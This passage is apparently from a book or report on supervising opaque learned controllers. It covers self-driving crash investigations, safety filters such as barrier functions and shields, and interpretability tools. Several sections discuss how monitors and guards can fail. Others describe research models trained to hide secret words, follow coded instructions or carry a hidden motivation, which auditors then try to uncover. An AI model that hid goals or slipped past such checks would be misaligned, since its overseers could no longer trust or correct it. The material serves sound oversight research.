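*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to a system closer to the learned tank controller. That system, which researchers in Canada are developing, uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person in the loop. The paper also covers a warning system for infections in premature babies and programs that generate images from text. It concludes that the main steps of STPA still work for AI, but that analysts have to adapt them to opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs.

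### Two collisions

Two accidents with self-driving cars show what can happen when a vehicle has a wrong model of its surroundings and the people responsible for it cannot see that model. Investigators reconstructed both accidents in unusual detail, although the accidents are several years old and later vehicles differ from the ones involved.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces how the software's representation of the woman changed.

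| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
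| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified her as crossing the road. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking so that the car would not react violently to false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert until the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. Until then, the tablet beside the operator had shown only the route and the car's movement.

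The operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about one second before the collision. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and could have seen the woman through the windscreen and braked without knowing anything about the software's model. The accident is therefore only limited evidence that a hidden model causes supervision to fail.

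The Uber crash is stronger evidence about how supervisors update their user models. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the automation driving, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cites research showing that people notice failures less often when automation rarely fails. Long experience of a reliable controller can make a supervisor worse at catching its mistakes. A display of the software's classifications might have warned an attentive operator that they kept changing, but reading it would have meant looking away from the road.

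In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the investigators' timelines. The car braked hard but hit her and ran over her with a front wheel. Its software treated the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the woman, who survived, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and stopped only because its software detected that a wheel was slipping.

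The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the Cruise robotaxi had the wrong location for the woman, for the part of the car that hit her, and for itself, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A camera on the car's left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation, which Cruise (2024) released, one of them had seen the woman land on the bonnet and heard the bumps. A person who knew that someone was probably under the car would not have moved it. But nobody had a chance to check the car's model against this knowledge before the car acted on the model. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff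 before it moved again.

Cruise's staff were also slow to correct their own understanding of the collision. Nearly three hours after it, the communications team drafted a statement saying the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision, after an engineer had examined technical data from the car.

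In both cases, the supervisors could not see the vehicle's model at the time, but investigators could later describe at least part of it in ordinary terms, such as "bicycle", "next lane" and "side impact". With a fully opaque controller, even an investigation might not establish what the controller had got wrong. Neither accident involved supervisors wrongly overruling a sound model. Such cases may well occur, but blocking a correct action seldom causes the sort of accident that leads to a public investigation.

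### The comparison with managing people

Supervision can work without access to the other party's process model, as it does in most organisations. Managers supervise employees whose minds they cannot read, and a chief executive can direct thousands of people who together know far more than any one person does. Barrett and colleagues point out that people and AI systems both rely on large neural networks that nobody fully understands, and that both can deceive.

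Managers can supervise employees adequately while knowing only some of what they think and checking only some of what they do. This is a good argument against the strongest version of the shared-model assumption, but managers have several advantages that a supervisor of a learned controller may lack.

A common set of concepts can help a manager check an employee's decision without knowing anything about the employee's brain. An employee who stops the pump at 45 centimetres can explain that the factory next door closes at three and demand is about to fall, and the manager can check the factory's hours. A network trained only to set the pump's speed cannot give such an explanation. An AI agent built on a language model can give one, and the supervisor could check the factory's hours, but it would still be unclear whether the stated reason determined the action.

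Managers can also use their own minds as a rough user model for other people. Almost any driver who had felt an impact and lost sight of a pedestrian would get out and look. Exponent concedes in its report, as Koopman notes, that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Someone who expected the same common sense from the Cruise car would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. Experience with other people is a poor guide to where a learned controller will fail, so its supervisor has to find out by testing and observing it.

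The Cruise car moved again long before anyone could have objected. Barrett and colleagues argue that when an AI acts much faster than its supervisor, the supervisor has to predict its actions instead of reacting to them, and that these predictions are likely to be poor. A bus driver in an emergency also acts too fast for a manager to intervene, but the bus company accepts this because it has tested the driver and knows roughly how people drive. When a tank takes an hour to run low, the supervisor has time to ask questions and look for other evidence, so speed is no reason to treat the tank's controller differently from an employee.

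People can also be held accountable for what they do. Berger and colleagues give this as one reason to keep humans involved in important decisions, since the law can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm. An employee who could be fired or taken to court has a reason to ask before doing something unusual. A learned controller has no such reason unless its training or design gives it an equivalent.

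When a controller causes harm, people bear the responsibility. After the San Francisco collision, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, and many of the company's leaders lost their jobs. Such consequences give companies a reason to build safer controllers, but they do not help a supervisor judge the next surprising action. Holding people responsible can also be unfair to the supervisor. A company that expects a supervisor to catch errors within a second, without warning, makes that person responsible for something few people could do.

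Managers can also limit the damage from one bad employee by asking the others. Employees differ in their training, loyalties and mistakes, so they are unlikely to all be wrong or dishonest in the same way. But if a company runs a thousand copies of one learned controller, every copy has the same process model. If that model is wrong about burst pipes, all thousand tanks are at risk in a hard frost.

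## Checking actions against a separate, readable model

People who cannot read a controller's model can still check its actions with a model they can read. Engineers leave the learned controller unchanged and put a safety filter between it and the process. The filter has its own simple model, and it changes or blocks an action when that model predicts that the action would breach a limit. The supervisor has to understand the filter, but not the controller.

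A filter's task is much smaller than the controller's. To prevent a tank from overflowing, a filter may need only the tank's level and capacity, and the rule that pumping raises the level. It can then rule out actions that would cause an overflow, but it does not check whether the remaining actions are sensible.

### Simplex, shields and barrier functions

Consider a small tank that overflows if the level passes 20 centimetres.

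The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that engineers haven't fully verified with a simple one that they have. A decision module uses the measured state to check whether the simple controller could still keep the process within its limits if it took over. The complex controller stays in charge until the state is about to pass the last point at which the simple controller could do so, and then the module switches to the simple controller. For example, if the water level must not exceed 20 centimetres, and the simple controller just stops the pump, the water left in a long pipe might still raise the level by 2 centimetres. The module would then have to switch before the level passes 18 centimetres.

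A shield checks actions one at a time, often those of a controller that learns by trial and error. Before the controller starts work, an algorithm uses a simplified model with finitely many states to compute which actions in each state leave a way to obey the rules from then on, even under the worst possible disturbances. If the controller then proposes an action that is not one of those computed for the model's current state, the shield replaces it with one that is. Some shields instead give the controller a list of permitted actions to choose from.

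The advance calculation matters when an action has delayed effects. Suppose the pump adds 1 centimetre per step and, once started, must run for three steps. If it starts at 18 and nobody draws water, the level is only 19 after the first step but reaches 21 by the third, so the shield forbids starting the pump above 17.

A control barrier function, written h, gives each state a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For the tank, h(x) = 20 − x, which is the room left above the water. A barrier filter takes in the current state and the requested action, predicts the next state with its own model, and tests whether

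h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(k))

The designer chooses a γ above 0 and at most 1, and each action may use no more than that fraction of the remaining room. If the requested action would use more, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes the test.

If every step passes, then after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value. This lower bound can shrink towards zero but never become negative, so a tank that starts out safe stays safe, provided the filter's model is right.

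### A filter on the tank

Suppose the level is 18, γ is 0.5 and the controller requests an inflow of 3. The filter's model is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), where u is the inflow. The room left is 2, so at least 1 must remain after this step:

20 − (18 + u) ≥ 0.5 × 2, which means u ≤ 1

The filter cuts the inflow from 3 to 1, and the level rises to 19. If the controller keeps requesting 3, the filter allows 0.5 at the next step and 0.25 at the one after, so the level approaches 20 without passing it. The filter would have let the tank fill completely in one step with γ = 1, but would have allowed an inflow of only 0.2 with γ = 0.1. Farther from the limit, the filter allows larger inflows. At a level of 10, γ = 0.5 allows up to 5, so a request for 3 goes through unchanged.

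A supervisor can follow this calculation without knowing why the controller requested 3. But the filter, like a cautious human supervisor, can block a sound action. Suppose the controller correctly predicted that people were about to draw 2.5 centimetres. Its request would have left the level at a safe 18.5, but the filter's model does not include the draw, so its correction leaves the level at 16.5. Because the filter interferes only near the limit, it blocks fewer sound actions than a rule that vetoes every surprise.

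A gap in the filter's model can also let an unsafe action through. Suppose storm water adds 2 centimetres during the same step, but the filter's model leaves out storm water. The filter cuts the request to 1 as before and predicts a level of 19. The actual level is 18 + 1 + 2 = 21, so the tank overflows even though the filter worked as designed.

If the model had included the storm water, the condition would have been 20 − (18 + u + 2) ≥ 1, or u ≤ −1. The pump can only add water, so no available action would have met this condition. Engineers could have prevented the overflow by leaving a margin. If they had treated 18 as the brim, the filter would have allowed no inflow and the level would have stopped at exactly 20. But the margin gives up a tenth of the tank's capacity all year round, and the tank still overflows if the storm adds 3 centimetres or lasts for two steps.

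The learned controller might have detected the storm from a pattern in the readings that comes before a rush of water, and stopped the pump in time. The filter would have passed that action, but its own model would not have gained any information about storms. If the controller had instead requested 3 because its training included no storms, the filter would not have caught the mistake, because its model left out storms too.

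### How much people need to understand

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that people must thoroughly understand any component on which safety depends, mainly because testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

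Understanding a design greatly reduces the testing it needs. If engineers have examined a design and are 95% confident that it has no faults, then n hours without a failure justify expecting about 10n more. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such examination infeasible for learned components, so they recommend surrounding these components with guards, some of which engineers can build and verify by conventional methods.

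In their terms, a guard relies on a local model, which describes the present situation, and a domain model, which describes how the situation can change. For the tank, the local model is the level and the domain model is the rule that pumping raises it. The storm exposed a fault in the domain model, but a fault in the local model can do the same damage. If a broken sensor reads 15 when the level is 18, the filter allows an inflow of 2.5 and the level reaches 20.5 without any storm.

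For some processes, engineers can verify both models. For example, a learned controller may fly an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain region of airspace. A conventional navigation system determines where the aircraft is, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft strays, so people can trust the arrangement without understanding the learned controller.

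A self-driving car is much harder to guard because the guard must detect pedestrians, which usually takes another learned system. A simple emergency-braking system could serve as a guard, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that braking is a crude response and does not prevent every kind of accident. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A sensitive guard may also force the main controller to reject the best manoeuvre because it would trigger the brakes.

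Adding a second learned system as a guard helps less than its failure rate suggests, because the two systems' failures may not be independent. If they are independent, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million. But Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm independence, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. It may be easier to change the task, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it does not need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

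In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) observe that engineers have long controlled systems they did not fully understand. In the mid-twentieth century, nobody could work out the complete behaviour of a jet engine or a chemical reactor from theory, so engineers measured a few important quantities and corrected them through feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone propose treating generative AI models the same way, with a feedback controller that acts while the model runs and does not require retraining it.

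Amo Alonso and Pavone divide how a model runs into four nested levels: how it combines the pieces of its input, how its layers process them, how it builds up an output, and how it interacts with the world. At the inner levels, the feedback controller can read and change the network's activity directly. They concede that interaction is the hardest level to govern, because there the controller observes only what the model does, can respond only by adding to the model's input, and cannot predict how the world will react. They conclude that control at this level should be "the last line of defense rather than the only one".

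This concession matters for safety filters, most of which work at the level of interaction. But a filter on the tank has an advantage over one on a chatbot, because it can change a command before the pump receives it and has a good model of what the pump does.

The two positions overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby accept an opaque controller if people understand its guard, and the jet engine's designers understood their sensors and feedback rules even though they could not fully model the engine. The disagreement is over what counts as enough evidence. The history of feedback control is a good reason to expect that engineers can make an opaque system behave well most of the time, but it does not show that they can limit failures to one in a billion hours when those failures do not follow any pattern they know.

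### Results on learned controllers

Filters have substantially reduced accidents in recent tests, though mostly in simulation. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tests a barrier filter on a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0.5 often completed its task but knocked into something else on the way, such as a glass.

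The filter's model is easy to inspect. It represents the object to avoid as one ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm as five more. At each step, the filter finds the movement closest to the requested one that keeps the arm's ellipsoids from closing in on the object too fast. Averaged over six ways the object could move or stay still, the filter reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. The share in which the robot completed its task without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%.

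The table gives the results for four of the six conditions, with 624 simulated attempts for each figure.

| Object's movement | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, with filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 50 mm and stops | 72.8% | 25.3% | 56.4% | 55.3% |
| Moves 150 mm and stops | 53.0% | 24.5% | 65.4% | 58.5% |
| Moves 300 mm and stops | 46.0% | 22.4% | 67.6% | 64.6% |
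| Moves back and forth over 300 mm | 59.6% | 36.5% | 68.6% | 62.8% |

The filter prevented many collisions, but it also kept some tasks from being completed. In the 50 mm condition, it prevented more collisions than two earlier filters, which reduced them to 42.5% and 57.7%. A physical arm carrying out four tasks touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

Even so, more than a quarter of the simulated attempts with the filter ended in a collision. The mathematical guarantee applies only if the object stays still, the filter has exact data on every position and shape, the arm starts in a safe position, and a permitted movement always exists. None of these is certain in practice. The filter updates the object's position only every fifth step, and the arm's elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids. When no permitted movement exists, as in the tank during the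 storm, the filter records the problem and carries out the controller's original request. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

The filter also needs one learned network to decide from the instruction and the camera image what the robot should avoid, and another to locate it. An engineer can read the resulting ellipsoid, but if it is in the wrong place, the filter will protect the wrong region. Bloomfield and Rushby would not count this filter as a verified guard.

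*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) goes further and learns the filter's own model, for systems where nobody has written down the dynamics, the controller or the barrier. In a fast racing task, its filter removed every unsafe episode without lowering the success rate, and it ran more than 100 times per second on one processor core. The filter always finds a command within actuator limits, but it may relax the learned safety conditions to do so. The racing result is the best of the recent tests, but the supervisor now has two learned models to worry about instead of one.

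Other designs make the filter less independent of the controller or harder to inspect. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that uses the controller's own attention, the part of the network that weighs different pieces of its input. This saves computation, but if the controller misses an obstacle, the filter may miss it too. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter for a mobile robot that uses only the robot's onboard observations, while the filters it is compared with receive the true position of the person the robot must avoid. This makes it more practical for real robots, but its errors are harder to trace to a wrong position.

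A filter can also slow a robot down instead of stopping it. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) proposes supervising Amazon's warehouse robots with a program based on STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier. The robots may move at up to 2 metres per second, but must slow to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of a person and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. The program would also slow a robot when its inputs no longer resemble its training data. In one scenario, a gradual change in the warehouse lighting reduces the accuracy of the robot's perception from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. These figures come from an analysis of what could go wrong, and Amazon had not yet started the planned 30-day trial with ten robots when Negri presented the design in March 2026.

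### Proofs and probability bounds

Some researchers want to extend the idea from simple limits to powerful AI systems' effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposed three components for this. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that people can check.

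In the tank example, the world model might give a 10% chance that a storm adds 2 centimetres in the next step, and the specification might allow at most a 1% chance of overflow. At a level of 18, adding 1 centimetre leads to 19 without a storm and 21 with one, so the chance of overflow is 10% and the verifier rejects the action. Adding nothing leads to 18 or 20, so the verifier accepts that action. This answer is better than the simple filter's, but it depends on the 10% figure and on the assumption that a storm never adds more than 2 centimetres. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals of this kind speculative.

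The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) first planned to use its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs and build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It has since changed course, moving £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to AI advancing faster than ARIA had expected and to countries becoming less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

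The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems, although projects from the first round continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027. The cybersecurity work may produce useful tools for safety filters, but the programme is no longer trying to show that a gatekeeper can supervise advanced AI in general.

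To reduce the work of writing a readable filter for a complicated process, the programme proposes that an AI search for a certificate, such as a barrier function, and that a small program people trust check it. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, and nobody has to understand the search. Ammann notes that people then mainly need to trust the specifications and assumptions, which they still have to read carefully. The programme also plans to check observations against the mathematical model while a system runs. In the tank example, such a monitor would have detected the storm when the level reached 21 instead of the predicted 19. That would be too late to prevent the first overflow but early enough to warn the supervisor that the filter's model is incomplete.

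Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, would use a learned predictor to estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm. A guardrail would block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that such a predictor would be safe. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training would reward the predictor only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for the effects of its answers. The predictor would therefore have no incentive to manipulate people. To cause serious harm, it would have to coordinate dishonest answers over a long period, which the training penalises.

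This argument concerns the predictor's motives more than its knowledge. LawZero says the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger AI agents built on the predictor, and that it rests on assumptions that experiments have yet to test. An honest predictor with no data on storm water would approve the same inflow as the tank's filter did. The predictor is also a learned system, so people could read its probabilities but would have to trust its training instead of inspecting its model. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still under construction.

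Gopinath's approach checks only whether each proposed change obeys stated rules, without predicting the world in general. It treats AI agents as opaque sources of proposals, so its guarantee does not depend on understanding how they reason. A proposal takes effect only if a checker has a proof that it satisfies the rules and every required party has agreed. Gopinath used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that a system of such checkers preserves its rules when engineers combine small parts into larger ones.

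One of Gopinath's examples shows that a system with a correct proof can still reach a state its supervisor has not approved and would refuse. Two agents share a budget of 10, and a human or automated supervisor approves only totals of up to 5. The first agent spends 2, the supervisor approves, and the second agent receives permission to act alone. It then spends 6. Only the budget applies between approvals, and the total of 8 is within it, so the checker accepts the total without asking the supervisor. The supervisor's last approved record still shows 2, and the supervisor would have refused 8.

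Gopinath also points out that a system can satisfy any safety rule by doing nothing. A filter that never lets water into the tank will certainly prevent overflows. The specification therefore needs a lower bound as well as an upper one:

required behaviours ⊆ possible behaviours ⊆ permitted behaviours

For the tank, the required behaviours might include refilling it from 10 centimetres to 18 when people need water. Engineers have to prove this separately from the safety rule.

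A proof also no longer applies when its assumptions fail. Gopinath recommends that a monitor classify each assumption as established, violated or unknown, treating missing or outdated evidence as unknown. The fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. If the tank's level sensor breaks, for instance, a backup controller that reads the same sensor is no help. The Lean proofs cover the mathematical model, but the version for real distributed systems is still a proposal, and its builders would have to show that the agents can act only through the checkers.

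### When nobody agrees on the state

A barrier filter needs state variables, a definition of which states are safe, and a model of how actions change the state. Engineers agree on all three for a tank, but they may not agree on any of them for an AI agent that reads documents, writes emails and runs programs.

Some of an agent's effects do have obvious variables. A filter can count the money an agent has spent, the files it has deleted and the people it has contacted. When the agent described earlier deleted thousands of current notes instead of old ones, a filter could have blocked the deletion of any note edited in the past year. This would have worked without access to the agent's reasoning, but somebody would first have had to decide what "old" meant.

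Other effects have no such variables. Whether an email misleads its reader depends on what the reader already believes and what the writer has left out. Whether a change to a program is harmful may depend on how another program uses it months later. Nobody can write an h(x) for these cases like the tank's 20 − x, so developers often use a measurable substitute.

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues for applying formal control theory to language models and illustrates the substitution. Perrier treats a model's behaviour as a single score that a controller should keep near a target, such as a toxicity score below some threshold. The score depends on the model's parameters and random noise. Perrier acknowledges that the states of an AI system's middle layers are high-dimensional and only partly observable, and suggests that probabilistic bounds may be more practical than absolute guarantees.

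With a substitute score, the mathematics still works, but the guarantee covers only the score. An email that politely reveals a password would have low toxicity and pass the filter. This is the storm-water problem again, but here the engineer cannot fix it by adding one more term to the equation, because each further score covers one more kind of harm and leaves others out. A predictor like Scientist AI could in principle judge an email as a whole, but using one would replace the readable model with another learned model.

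Changing the task can restore some of the missing variables, as it did for the shuttle bus. For example, an agent can be allowed to write emails but not send them, so that none goes out without a person's approval. The filter then only needs to distinguish a draft from a sent message. The person still has to judge the email's content, but the filter gives them time to do so. Organisations can also cap what an agent may spend or access without modelling its decisions.

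Once developers have chosen a variable, they can test how far a supervisor's corrections can move it. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe such a test of how formally the language model Gemma3-4B writes. Even after five rounds of feedback asking for more or less formal writing, users could reliably reach barely half the range of formality.

The test needs no theory of how the model works, only enough sampled conversations. If researchers divide the range into 20 bands and start from a fixed prompt, 117 conversations give a 95% chance of finding every band that the corrections reach at least 5% of the time. Finding bands that the corrections reach only once in 10,000 attempts would take about 60,000 conversations, so a harmful action that rare could easily be missing from a smaller sample.

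## Reading the controller's model from its internals and its reports

In the storm example, the learned controller might have predicted the rush of water, while the safety filter's model left out storms. If people could read that prediction inside the controller, they could judge its decision to stop the pump and improve the filter. Engineers can look for such information with probes, as researchers did in the Othello and Sokoban networks, or with a second AI system that translates the controller's internal activity into text. If the controller uses language, they can also read its written reasoning or ask it questions.

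### Probes for known variables

Suppose the tank controller's network produces a list of numbers h at each step. To build a probe for some quantity, such as the water level, engineers record h on many occasions together with the true value. They then choose a list of weights w and a constant b so that

w · h + b

comes as close as possible to the true values. (The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results.) This is much like recovering T from labelled states in the cart example, but with thousands of numbers and imperfect labels. The finished probe outputs an estimate in centimetres at every step and costs almost nothing to run. Engineers check it on recordings that they did not use for fitting.

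A probe can pass this check and still misrepresent the controller. Suppose engineers want to know how much demand the controller expects in the next hour. They cannot measure an expectation, so they use the demand that actually followed as the label. If the controller always expects 2 centimetres too much, the fitting sets b to −2 to compensate. When the controller expects 8 and people draw 6, the probe outputs 6. It predicts demand perfectly but hides the mistake that makes the controller pump too much. To find the mistake, engineers would have to alter the activity and watch the pump, as Bush and colleagues altered the Sokoban agent's plans.

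A probe may also pick up the wrong quantity when two quantities agree throughout the recordings. While the gauge works, its reading equals the water level, so a probe for either one fits the same labels. If the gauge later sticks at 50 and the level falls to 45, a probe for the level will output 45 and a probe for the reading will output 50. Engineers can tell the two probes apart only with labelled examples of broken gauges, and they need new examples for every other way the reading and the level could differ.

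Probes also detect only what someone has thought to label. Labels are useful where they exist. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes changing the network instead of the tool that reads it. It trains the network together with linear functions that predict quantities outside the network, so that people can decode the information. A tank controller trained this way would have to choose the pump's speed and also represent the tank's level an hour ahead in a form that a linear function can read. Engineers would still need to check that the pump's speed depends on that forecast and not on a different one elsewhere in the network.

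### Questions about internal activity

Some newer tools output words, so engineers do not have to choose a variable in advance. The simplest are "lenses", which turn a language model's activity at an intermediate layer into a list of words or pieces of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that more reliably reveals the intermediate quantities a model uses in its reasoning. Engineers still have to interpret the list, because "level, storm, stop" could mean that the controller expects a storm or that it has ruled one out.

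An activation oracle takes a language model's recorded activity and answers questions about it in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by further training a copy of the model they wanted to study. They run the original model on some text, record its activity, and add the recorded values to the copy's activity at placeholder positions in a prompt. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as whether the text was positive. They trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the training took ten hours on one high-end chip.

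The main tests used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle was not trained on activity from models like these, but it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activity. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. A method that used only prompts did better than reading the models' activity on one of the three kinds of secret.

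The team also gave the oracle the difference in a model's activity before and after further training. The oracle could usually identify the subject of that training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as an earlier technique that needed tuning for each task. If this worked on controllers, engineers could use it to check what an update had changed.

A correct answer does not prove that the oracle has read anything beyond the input. Activity recorded at the end of a text contains a lot of information about the text, so an oracle could reconstruct the words and answer from those. Researchers call this text inversion, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. For the tank, an oracle that worked this way would tell the supervisor about the recent sensor readings, which the supervisor already has, and nothing about what the controller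 concluded from them.

To rule out text inversion, Karvonen, Chua and their co-workers trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model only a person's name. The oracle had to find the person's favourite food or sport in the model's activity, because the text did not contain it. Oracle training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for the open models, and accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the highest achievable accuracy is unknown, and linear probes reached only 25% on a similar dataset.

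Oracles are also not trained to express uncertainty, so they usually guess when the activity contains little relevant information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where the oracle does not report a concept that is present in the activity. So if an oracle does not mention a storm, the supervisor cannot conclude that the controller has not predicted one.

### Checking a translation by reversing it

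Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they study. The first, the verbaliser, turns a piece of activity h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover h. Training makes the average of

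‖h − AR(z)‖²

as small as possible, where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists of numbers. The researchers report a score on which 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 is perfect. Before the main training, both copies practise on summaries written by another language model, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

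A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activity, but the text can still be false. Suppose the activity is a single number, 1 if the tank controller predicts that the level will rise and −1 if it predicts a fall. A verbaliser could write "falling" for 1 and "rising" for −1, and the reconstructor could learn to reverse the swap. The score would then be perfect even though every explanation was wrong. The training on ordinary summaries and the penalty that keeps the verbaliser's language close to normal make such a complete swap unlikely, but the score still doesn't measure whether each statement is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) both make this objection.

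The explanations tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. For a text about a dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring words. People can easily catch false claims about the text by reading it, but they have no text to compare with a claim that the model is planning something.

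According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims does not fall as training goes on. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported details.

Chen's paper points to a weakness in the score. One explanation might fit activity that is −1 or 1 with equal probability, while another fits activity that is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2. In both cases the best single guess is 0, and the average squared error is 1. The score therefore doesn't reward the verbaliser for distinguishing the two. Chen's alternative trains on the whole distribution of activity compatible with an explanation. Across three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported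 details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true statements and penalised false ones directly, using another language model as the judge. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague, but doing it for a short period at the end made them substantially more accurate. They also found that the tool's ability to reveal how a model does mental arithmetic improved early in training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. One possible reason is that copying the input text is a good way to reconstruct the activity, so the explanations include that text in place of the details an auditor needs.

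### Whether the translations help people predict behaviour

Natural language autoencoders have helped automated auditors find a model's hidden motivation. In a test described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers trained a model to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors using the autoencoders identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the data that caused it. Auditors using other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

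Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the explanation of its activity mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. This redirected the rhyme about half the time, so the explanation captured at least part of the plan.

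Unlike an auditor, a supervisor usually wants to know what made the controller act as it did and what would have made it act otherwise. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the tools help answer these questions. They collected thousands of puzzling responses from language models, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated a random-number function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

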